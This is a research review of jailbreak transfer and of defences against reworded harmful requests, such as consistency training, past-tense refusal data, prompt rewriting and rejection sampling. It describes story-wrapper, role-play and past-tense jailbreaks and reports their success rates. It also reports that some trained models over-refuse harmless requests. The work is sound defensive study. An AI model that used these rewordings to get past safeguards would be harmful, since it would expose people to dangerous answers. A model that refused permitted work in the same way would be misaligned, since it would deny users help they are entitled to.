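A jailbreak's strength on one model better predicted its success on another when the two models were more similar on harmless prompts. Jailbreaks never transferred weakly between highly similar models, though they also transferred strongly between some dissimilar ones. Similar models often come from the same developer and have had similar safety training, which could explain the pattern. To test whether similarity itself improves transfer, Angell and colleagues trained one model to imitate another's answers to harmless requests. Jailbreaks then transferred better between the two, even though the imitator had never seen the other's responses to harmful requests. The researchers conclude that jailbreaks exploit a flaw in how models represent text in general, not only gaps in safety training.

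This supports a link between jailbreaks and how models represent harmless text, which must exist if jailbreaks and wording sensitivity have a common cause. But it concerns which jailbreaks two models share, and doesn't show how sensitive either model is to wording. Two models could represent text the same way and both be very sensitive to wording, or both be barely sensitive.

A direct test would give the same models two sets of prompts. The first would state harmless constraints in several equivalent wordings, with enough replies to separate the wording gap from chance. The second would contain plain harmful requests and paraphrases that people had judged equivalent, with the same number of attempts at each. Researchers would measure how much more often the models gave harmful answers to the paraphrases than to the plain requests. They would also have to measure over-refusal and general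 ability, because a more capable model may do better on both sets for unrelated reasons.

Such a test would be limited by the number of models. With 20 unrelated models, a correlation must exceed about 0.44 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and the threshold is higher if some models come from the same family. Even a strong correlation could mean only that careful developers build models that do well on most tests.

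Changing the training of a single model would be more convincing. *Mood Matters* offers a starting point with its three versions of Llama, since training on refusal examples in varied forms cut the success rate of harmful requests phrased as conditionals from 85% to 8%. The versions' scores on IFEval, the benchmark of constraints that code can check, barely differed (61.8% with refusals of commands only and 62.9% with varied forms). But IFEval states each constraint in one way, so finding out whether the wording gap changed would require running the same models on several rephrasings of each prompt. If varied refusals also narrowed the gap on word limits, the two failures would probably have a common cause. If the gap stayed the same, developers would have to fix them separately. The reverse experiment, training on varied word limits and testing on reworded harmful requests, would show whether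 the result holds in both directions.

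## Making models respond to meaning rather than wording

Developers can make a model less sensitive to wording by training it on prompts that it handles inconsistently. They can also rewrite the prompt or choose among several generated replies, without retraining the model. Most of these methods target jailbreaks, and studies of them usually consider written constraints only to check whether the defence makes the model worse at following them.

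### Consistency training

In consistency training, the model's own good answers serve as the training examples. Suppose a library's chatbot refuses to show a user what her neighbour borrowed, but gives her the list when she asks for it as part of a detective story. Its developers would take three steps:

1. They pair the plain request, called the clean prompt, with the version set in a story, called the wrapped prompt.
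2. They give the model the clean prompt and record its answer, which here is a refusal.
3. They train the model to give the recorded answer to the wrapped prompt.

This output-based method is bias-augmented consistency training, or BCT. Irpan and colleagues took it from Chua and colleagues (2025), who designed it to reduce biases such as sycophancy. Training lowers the loss

L = −Σ log P(yₖ | wrapped prompt, y₁ … yₖ₋₁),

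where yₖ is the kth token of the recorded answer. The loss is small when the model would probably give that answer despite the story. If the developers change their policy, they can record new answers from a model that follows it.

Activation consistency training, or ACT, works on the model's internal numbers instead of its words. To see whether this could help, Irpan and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B multiple-choice questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. The model normally resisted the suggestion 49% of the time. When they overwrote its internal numbers at every layer with those from the clean prompt, it resisted 86% of the time, and when they did so at only one layer, 65%. ACT trains the model to produce the clean numbers by itself, using the loss

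L = average over t and l of ‖h(θ, t, l, wrapped) − h(θ₀, t, l, clean)‖².

h is the set of internal numbers at token position t after layer l, θ is the model's current parameters, and θ₀ is its parameters before training. The double bars and the exponent give the squared distance between the clean prompt's numbers and the wrapped prompt's numbers. If the clean prompt produced 2 and −1 and the wrapped prompt produced 5 and 3, the squared distance would be 3² + 4² = 25. The clean prompt's numbers stay fixed as the target. The average covers only the tokens that the two prompts share at the end, because training on every position made the models behave erratically.

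For the jailbreak experiments, Irpan and colleagues wrapped harmful requests from HarmBench in several ways. They kept only the pairs in which the model refused the clean prompt and answered the wrapped one, which left between 830 and 1,330 examples. They tested the trained models on two other sets of jailbreaks and on two sets of harmless prompts that look harmful. Each cell in the table gives the result before training, after ACT and after BCT.

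| Model | ClearHarm jailbreaks that succeeded | WildguardTest jailbreaks that succeeded | Harmless XSTest prompts answered | Harmless WildJailbreak prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 54.4% / 16.9% / 2.1% | 39.2% / 21.9% / 16.8% | 69.8% / 69.8% / 67.4% | 95.2% / 93.3% / 92.2% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.3% / 13.5% / 3.5% | 44.4% / 24.6% / 17.4% | 74.4% / 75.6% / 72.1% | 93.3% / 95.2% / 90.5% |
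| Gemma 3 4B | 88.8% / 72.4% / 33.7% | 51.4% / 43.2% / 20.3% | 89.5% / 89.5% / 86.0% | 98.1% / 100% / 92.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4% / 56.3% / 11.0% | 55.5% / 38.7% / 18.4% | 93.0% / 94.2% / 93.0% | 97.1% / 100% / 89.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67.8% / 52.2% / 2.9% | 47.2% / 24.0% / 8.4% | 89.5% / 81.4% / 77.9% | 98.1% / 95.2% / 73.1% |

BCT stopped more jailbreaks than ACT in every model, but it also caused more over-refusal. After BCT, Gemini refused about 27% of the harmless WildJailbreak prompts, compared with 2% before. Some of the other BCT settings that Irpan and colleagues tried on Gemini reduced helpfulness less but also improved safety less. The researchers also left out the usual examples of harmless requests that the model should answer, and they expect adding these would reduce over-refusal.

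ACT caused little over-refusal, partly because it changed the models' behavior less. More than half of the ClearHarm jailbreaks still worked on Gemini and both Gemma 3 models after ACT. Irpan and colleagues write that ACT had virtually no impact on refusals of harmless requests, but the share of XSTest prompts that Gemini answered fell by 8 percentage points. With only 86 XSTest prompts, that drop could be due to chance.

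It is less clear that a model's own answers make better training examples than another model's. When Irpan and colleagues trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on answers by the older Gemini 2.0 Flash, 11.2% of ClearHarm jailbreaks succeeded, compared with 2.9% after BCT. But the model also answered more of the harmless WildJailbreak prompts, 87.5% compared with 73.1% after BCT. Much of the benefit may therefore come from showing the model refusals of wrapped requests, whichever model wrote them. In the sycophancy experiments, the older examples came from the much weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, and training on them cut Gemini's accuracy on a general knowledge test from 90.3% to 66.4%, while BCT left it at 89.1%.

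Even when BCT makes a model's answers consistent, the model may still represent the clean and wrapped prompts differently. In the sycophancy experiments on Gemma 3 4B, BCT moved the activations for the two prompts further apart. Training Gemini with both BCT and ACT gave about the same jailbreak results as BCT alone.

### Correcting the model's current answers

BCT records its target answers once, before training starts. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, published in May 2026, instead has the model write new answers to the wrapped prompt throughout training and corrects those. "On-policy" means that the answers come from the model as it currently is. A frozen copy of the original model, the teacher, reads the clean prompt and rates each token of the new answer:

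δₜ = log P_model(yₜ | wrapped prompt, earlier tokens) − log P_teacher(yₜ | clean prompt, earlier tokens).

Suppose that, given the wrapped prompt, the model assigns a probability of 0.6 to "Sure" as the first token of its answer, while the teacher, given the clean prompt, assigns it 0.01. Then δ is log 60, or about 4.1, and training makes "Sure" less likely. If the teacher assigns a token a higher probability than the model does, δ is negative and training makes the token more likely.

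The researchers trained three models on 100 harmful requests, each paired with a jailbreak that put the request in a role-play or other scenario, and tested them on 100 different requests of the same kind. They also trained a separate attacking model against each defended model and gave each one up to 40 tries at each of 83 requests it had not trained on. GPQA-Diamond tests graduate-level science, MATH-500 tests mathematics, and IFEval tests whether a model follows written constraints that code can check.

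| Model and training | Fixed jailbreaks that succeeded | Requests the attacking model got answered | GPQA-Diamond | MATH-500 | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before | 31.6% | 95% | 40.9% | 89.2% | 84.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, BCT | 0.0% | 16.9% | 39.4% | 87.6% | 45.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, on-policy | 0.0% | 0.0% | 43.4% | 88.6% | 68.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, before | 37.8% | 100% | 57.1% | 80.8% | 84.1% |
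| Qwen3-8B, BCT | 4.1% | 12.0% | 16.7% | 57.4% | 76.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, on-policy | 0.0% | 1.2% | 37.9% | 59.2% | 76.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b, before | 36.2% | 94% | 62.6% | 90.6% | 74.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b, BCT | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.5% | 6.8% | 10.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b, on-policy | 1.1% | 0.0% | 57.6% | 88.4% | 62.1% |

The paper is inconsistent about how well BCT resisted the attacking model. The abstract says BCT held off 87% of attacks on average, meaning 13% succeeded, but the main text says about 5% succeeded, and the results in the table average 9.6%. The on-policy method did better than BCT on any of these figures. However, the attacks resembled the training examples, so the results give little evidence about past-tense questions or other plain rewordings.

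The degradation is "minimal", as the title claims, only by comparison with BCT. On-policy training lowered Qwen3-8B's score by 19 points on GPQA-Diamond and 22 on MATH-500. BCT severely damaged gpt-oss-20b, which then scored 3.5% on a multiple-choice test where guessing would give about 25%. Its perfect record against the attacking model is therefore weak evidence of safety, since a model that answers almost nothing correctly is also unlikely to give a useful harmful answer. The training settings may explain part of this collapse. The researchers ran BCT for five to nine passes over the data at a learning rate ten times that of the on-policy method, while Irpan and colleagues used a single pass and saw no comparable damage.

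All three models also became worse at following written constraints. With on-policy training, their IFEval scores fell by 8 to 16 points. If jailbreaks and failures to follow constraints shared a cause that this training fixed, the scores should have held steady or risen. But the training could have fixed a shared cause and done unrelated damage that hid the gain. IFEval also doesn't measure sensitivity to wording.

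On-policy training also takes more compute, because the model writes three to eight answers to each prompt at every step and the teacher rates them all. In the jailbreak experiments, on-policy training took about 16 hours in total, and BCT took about 20 minutes.

### Adding past-tense refusals

Developers who know which wordings get past refusals can add examples of them to the training data. Andriushchenko and Flammarion did this for past-tense questions with GPT-3.5 Turbo. They paired 394 past-tense versions of 50 harmful requests with the same short refusal and mixed them with ordinary conversations. They then tested the model on 50 other harmful requests and measured over-refusal on 100 harmless requests about similar topics.

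| Share of refusals in the training data | Ordinary conversations, approximately | Past-tense requests that succeeded in 20 attempts | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 19,300 | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 7,500 | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 3,500 | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 900 | 0% | 61% |

Every mixture contained the same number of refusals, so the over-refusal came from having too few ordinary conversations. When refusals made up 5% of the mixture, the attack no longer worked, and a larger share only made the model refuse harmless requests more often. The model trained with 2% refusals resisted past-tense requests about as well as Llama-3 8B and over-refused much less. Andriushchenko and Flammarion expect that more data would further improve the balance between resisting the attack and over-refusing.

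The experiment tested new requests but used the same kind of rewording as the training examples. It therefore shows that a model can learn to refuse past-tense requests it has not seen before, but not whether it would also refuse other rewordings. The model could also have learned to refuse past-tense questions about sensitive subjects, including those a history student might ask. Testing harmless questions such as "How did medieval towns punish thieves?" would show whether this had happened. Training on refusals of requests in varied grammatical forms covers more rewordings at once, but in *Mood Matters* it made refusals of plain commands less reliable.

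### Rewriting the prompt

A company that cannot retrain its model can still change the prompt before the model responds to it. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (Ji, Hou and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that makes several copies of the prompt and rewrites each, for example by paraphrasing, summarising or translating it. The model responds to every rewritten copy, and a judge decides which replies are refusals. The system then returns a random reply from the majority, whether those are refusals or answers.

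The best way to rewrite a prompt depends on the prompt. Correcting the spelling removes most of a string of odd characters, while a summary may drop a fictional scene. Ji and colleagues therefore trained a small network to choose the rewriting for each prompt. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, it cut the success rate of jailbreaks written by another model from 76.0% to 6.7%. When the attacker could test its prompts against the defended system, the rate was 22.0%, compared with 57.3% for the undefended model. The study tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, Vicuna and Llama-2, which are all old, so the results may not apply to current models.

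One of the seven rewritings puts every verb in the past tense. Used alone, it reduced the success rate of model-written jailbreaks on Vicuna from 93.7% to 53.3%, even though past-tense questions get past the refusals of many models. Changing the tense may disrupt the elaborate wording that these jailbreaks rely on and that plain requests lack.

Taking a majority vote across rewritten copies of a prompt makes the model's more common behaviour even more likely. If each of five copies independently has a 20% chance of producing a harmful answer, most of the answers will be harmful about 6% of the time; if the chance is 80%, this rises to about 94%. Smoothing therefore helps only when rewriting usually restores the refusal. In the talk *LLM Safety Training & Semantically Related Natural Prompts*, Addepalli reported that natural rewordings can survive defences that perturb the prompt.

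Rewriting can also damage legitimate instructions. In one of Ji and colleagues' examples, the user asks for a film review in English and entirely in lower case, and the summary keeps the lower-case requirement but drops the English one. When the trained network chose the rewritings, compliance with IFEval's constraints fell from 64.3% to 59.4% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 44.7% to 31.1% for Llama-2. The system also has to rewrite, answer and judge every copy, which added about three seconds per prompt with four graphics processors working in parallel.

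### Choosing among several replies

Rejection sampling generates several replies to the same, unchanged prompt and keeps one that passes a check. Dong and colleagues tested it on IFEval++, where a model gets credit for a group of ten related prompts only if it succeeds on all ten. They counted a prompt as a success if at least one of n replies met its constraints. With three replies per prompt, the small models Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B overtook LLaMA-3.3-70B, the best open-weight model in the main test. The gains levelled off at about twelve replies.

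A calculation shows why a few extra replies help so much. If each reply has an 80% chance of passing, a model with one try per prompt passes ten prompts in a row about 11% of the time. With three tries per prompt, it has a 99.2% chance of passing each prompt at least once, and about a 92% chance of doing so on all ten. Extra tries help little on prompts that the model almost never follows, which would explain why the curve levels off.

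Rejection sampling hides many of the failures from the user, but it does not make the model less sensitive to wording. It requires up to twelve times as many replies and a program that can recognise a good one. Jailbreak defences have no equally simple check. A developer could have a second model look for harmful replies, but that model could make the same two errors as the first, missing some harmful replies and blocking harmless ones.

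Letting the model reason for longer also uses more computation per reply. It usually improved reliability in the four models that Dong and colleagues tested, particularly GPT-5-mini, but it made Qwen3-32B less reliable.

### Deciding which differences should matter

A school's homework chatbot might give pupils hints and teachers full solutions. Consistency training could teach the model to ignore added text such as "I'm the teacher and I need the answer key." If the developers treat this text as a wrapper, the chatbot will refuse real teachers, but if they treat it as legitimate context, pupils can get full solutions by claiming to be teachers. More training cannot settle which treatment is right, because that depends on how many pupils would lie, how much harm the solutions would do, and whether the school can verify who is asking.

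The same problem affects opinions. In one of Irpan and colleagues' examples, the added text is a claim that a maths expert usually gives a certain answer, which the model should learn to disregard. In their sycophancy training, the suggested answer was always wrong, so the model was always right to ignore it. Outside the experiment, an expert's opinion is evidence, and a model that is unsure of an answer should give it some weight. A model that applied this training too broadly could ignore a pharmacist who corrects it about a drug.

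Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that their models might learn to ignore too much, and that they did not test for this exhaustively. They also point out that consistency training could make a model consistently unsafe. If the model already answers the clean version of a harmful request, the method will teach it to answer the wrapped versions too, so they removed such requests from the training data. People still had to choose the clean prompts, the wrappers and the filters.

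On-policy training can also teach a model to act as if information were present instead of absent. In another experiment, the teacher's prompt included a safety fact, such as that children under two should not eat uncut cherry tomatoes, while the model in training saw only a request for a toddler's snack. The model learned to mention the danger without the reminder. This experiment and the jailbreak experiment used the same loss, and only the researchers' choice of which prompt to give the teacher determined whether the model learned to remember the extra text or ignore it.

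Developers therefore also need training pairs in which the answer should change, such as a verified teacher and a pupil each asking for the answer key. In all of Irpan and colleagues' jailbreak pairs, the right answer to both prompts was to refuse, so a model could do well in training by refusing any request that seemed to be in a jailbreak wrapper. That may be part of why BCT made Gemini over-refuse so much. If the training data also included harmless requests in the same wrappers, refusing every wrapped request would no longer work.

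Word limits are an easier case because a checker can confirm that two wordings require the same thing. Developers could use "Answer using exactly eight words" as the clean prompt and "Avoid using any number of words other than eight" as the wrapped one, and keep only the recorded answers with eight words.

### Advice for people who write constraints

Most people who write constraints cannot retrain the model, so they have to work with the wording and the output. The evidence favours stating a requirement affirmatively. "Answer using exactly eight words" worked better than most of the negative versions, and affirmative rules about keywords and code comments did better on average. But GPT-4o mini produced valid JSON more often when the instruction began with "avoid", and Claude Opus 5 followed the negative rule about code comments nearly as well as the positive one. Some prohibitions have no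 affirmative equivalent. "Do not name any customers" permits too many replies to list, and a list of allowed subjects would be a different rule. Models often obey such prohibitions when they have good alternatives to the forbidden words.

Placing the target early in the sentence is sensible, though the evidence for it is limited. Moving the number to the end of the sentence lowered compliance with word limits, but it also split the usual phrase "exactly N words", and keeping that phrase together may matter more than its position. The advice also applies only within a sentence, since moving a rule within a coding agent's file made no measurable difference in McMillan's study.

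Needless conditions are worth removing. The conditional version of the code-comment rule did worse than the direct one with both Claude models. A condition that limits when a rule applies has to stay, and adding one sometimes helps, as it seemed to when Chu's prompt specified which actions needed approval. Unnecessary requirements can also hurt, even when they are compatible with the original ones. In Dong and colleagues' tests, adding them reduced GPT-5's reliability more than rephrasing did.

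A program should check the output wherever possible, because even the best wording of the word limit failed about half the time. A checker can be too strict, for example by rejecting correct JSON inside code-block markers, and it can accept a reply that meets the word limit but answers the wrong question. Generating several replies and keeping a good one is safe only before an agent does something irreversible, such as sending an email or placing an order.

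Finally, anyone who relies on a constraint should test several wordings on the model that will use it, since a wording that helps one model can hurt another. Asking the model which prompts it will follow helps little. When Dong and colleagues had two Qwen models rate their confidence, the models gave a followed prompt a higher rating than an unfollowed one only slightly more often than chance. Choosing the prompt whose text was more predictable to the model worked no better. This is a reason to be cautious about picking the most familiar wording, although the prompts also differed in difficulty.

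The test needs enough replies to distinguish a better wording from a lucky one. With 100 replies per wording and compliance near 50%, two equally good wordings can easily differ by up to 14 points by chance. Reducing that margin to 5 points takes nearly 800 replies per wording. The best-scoring of many wordings will also look better than it is, so it needs retesting on new tasks before anyone relies on it, and again whenever the provider changes the model.
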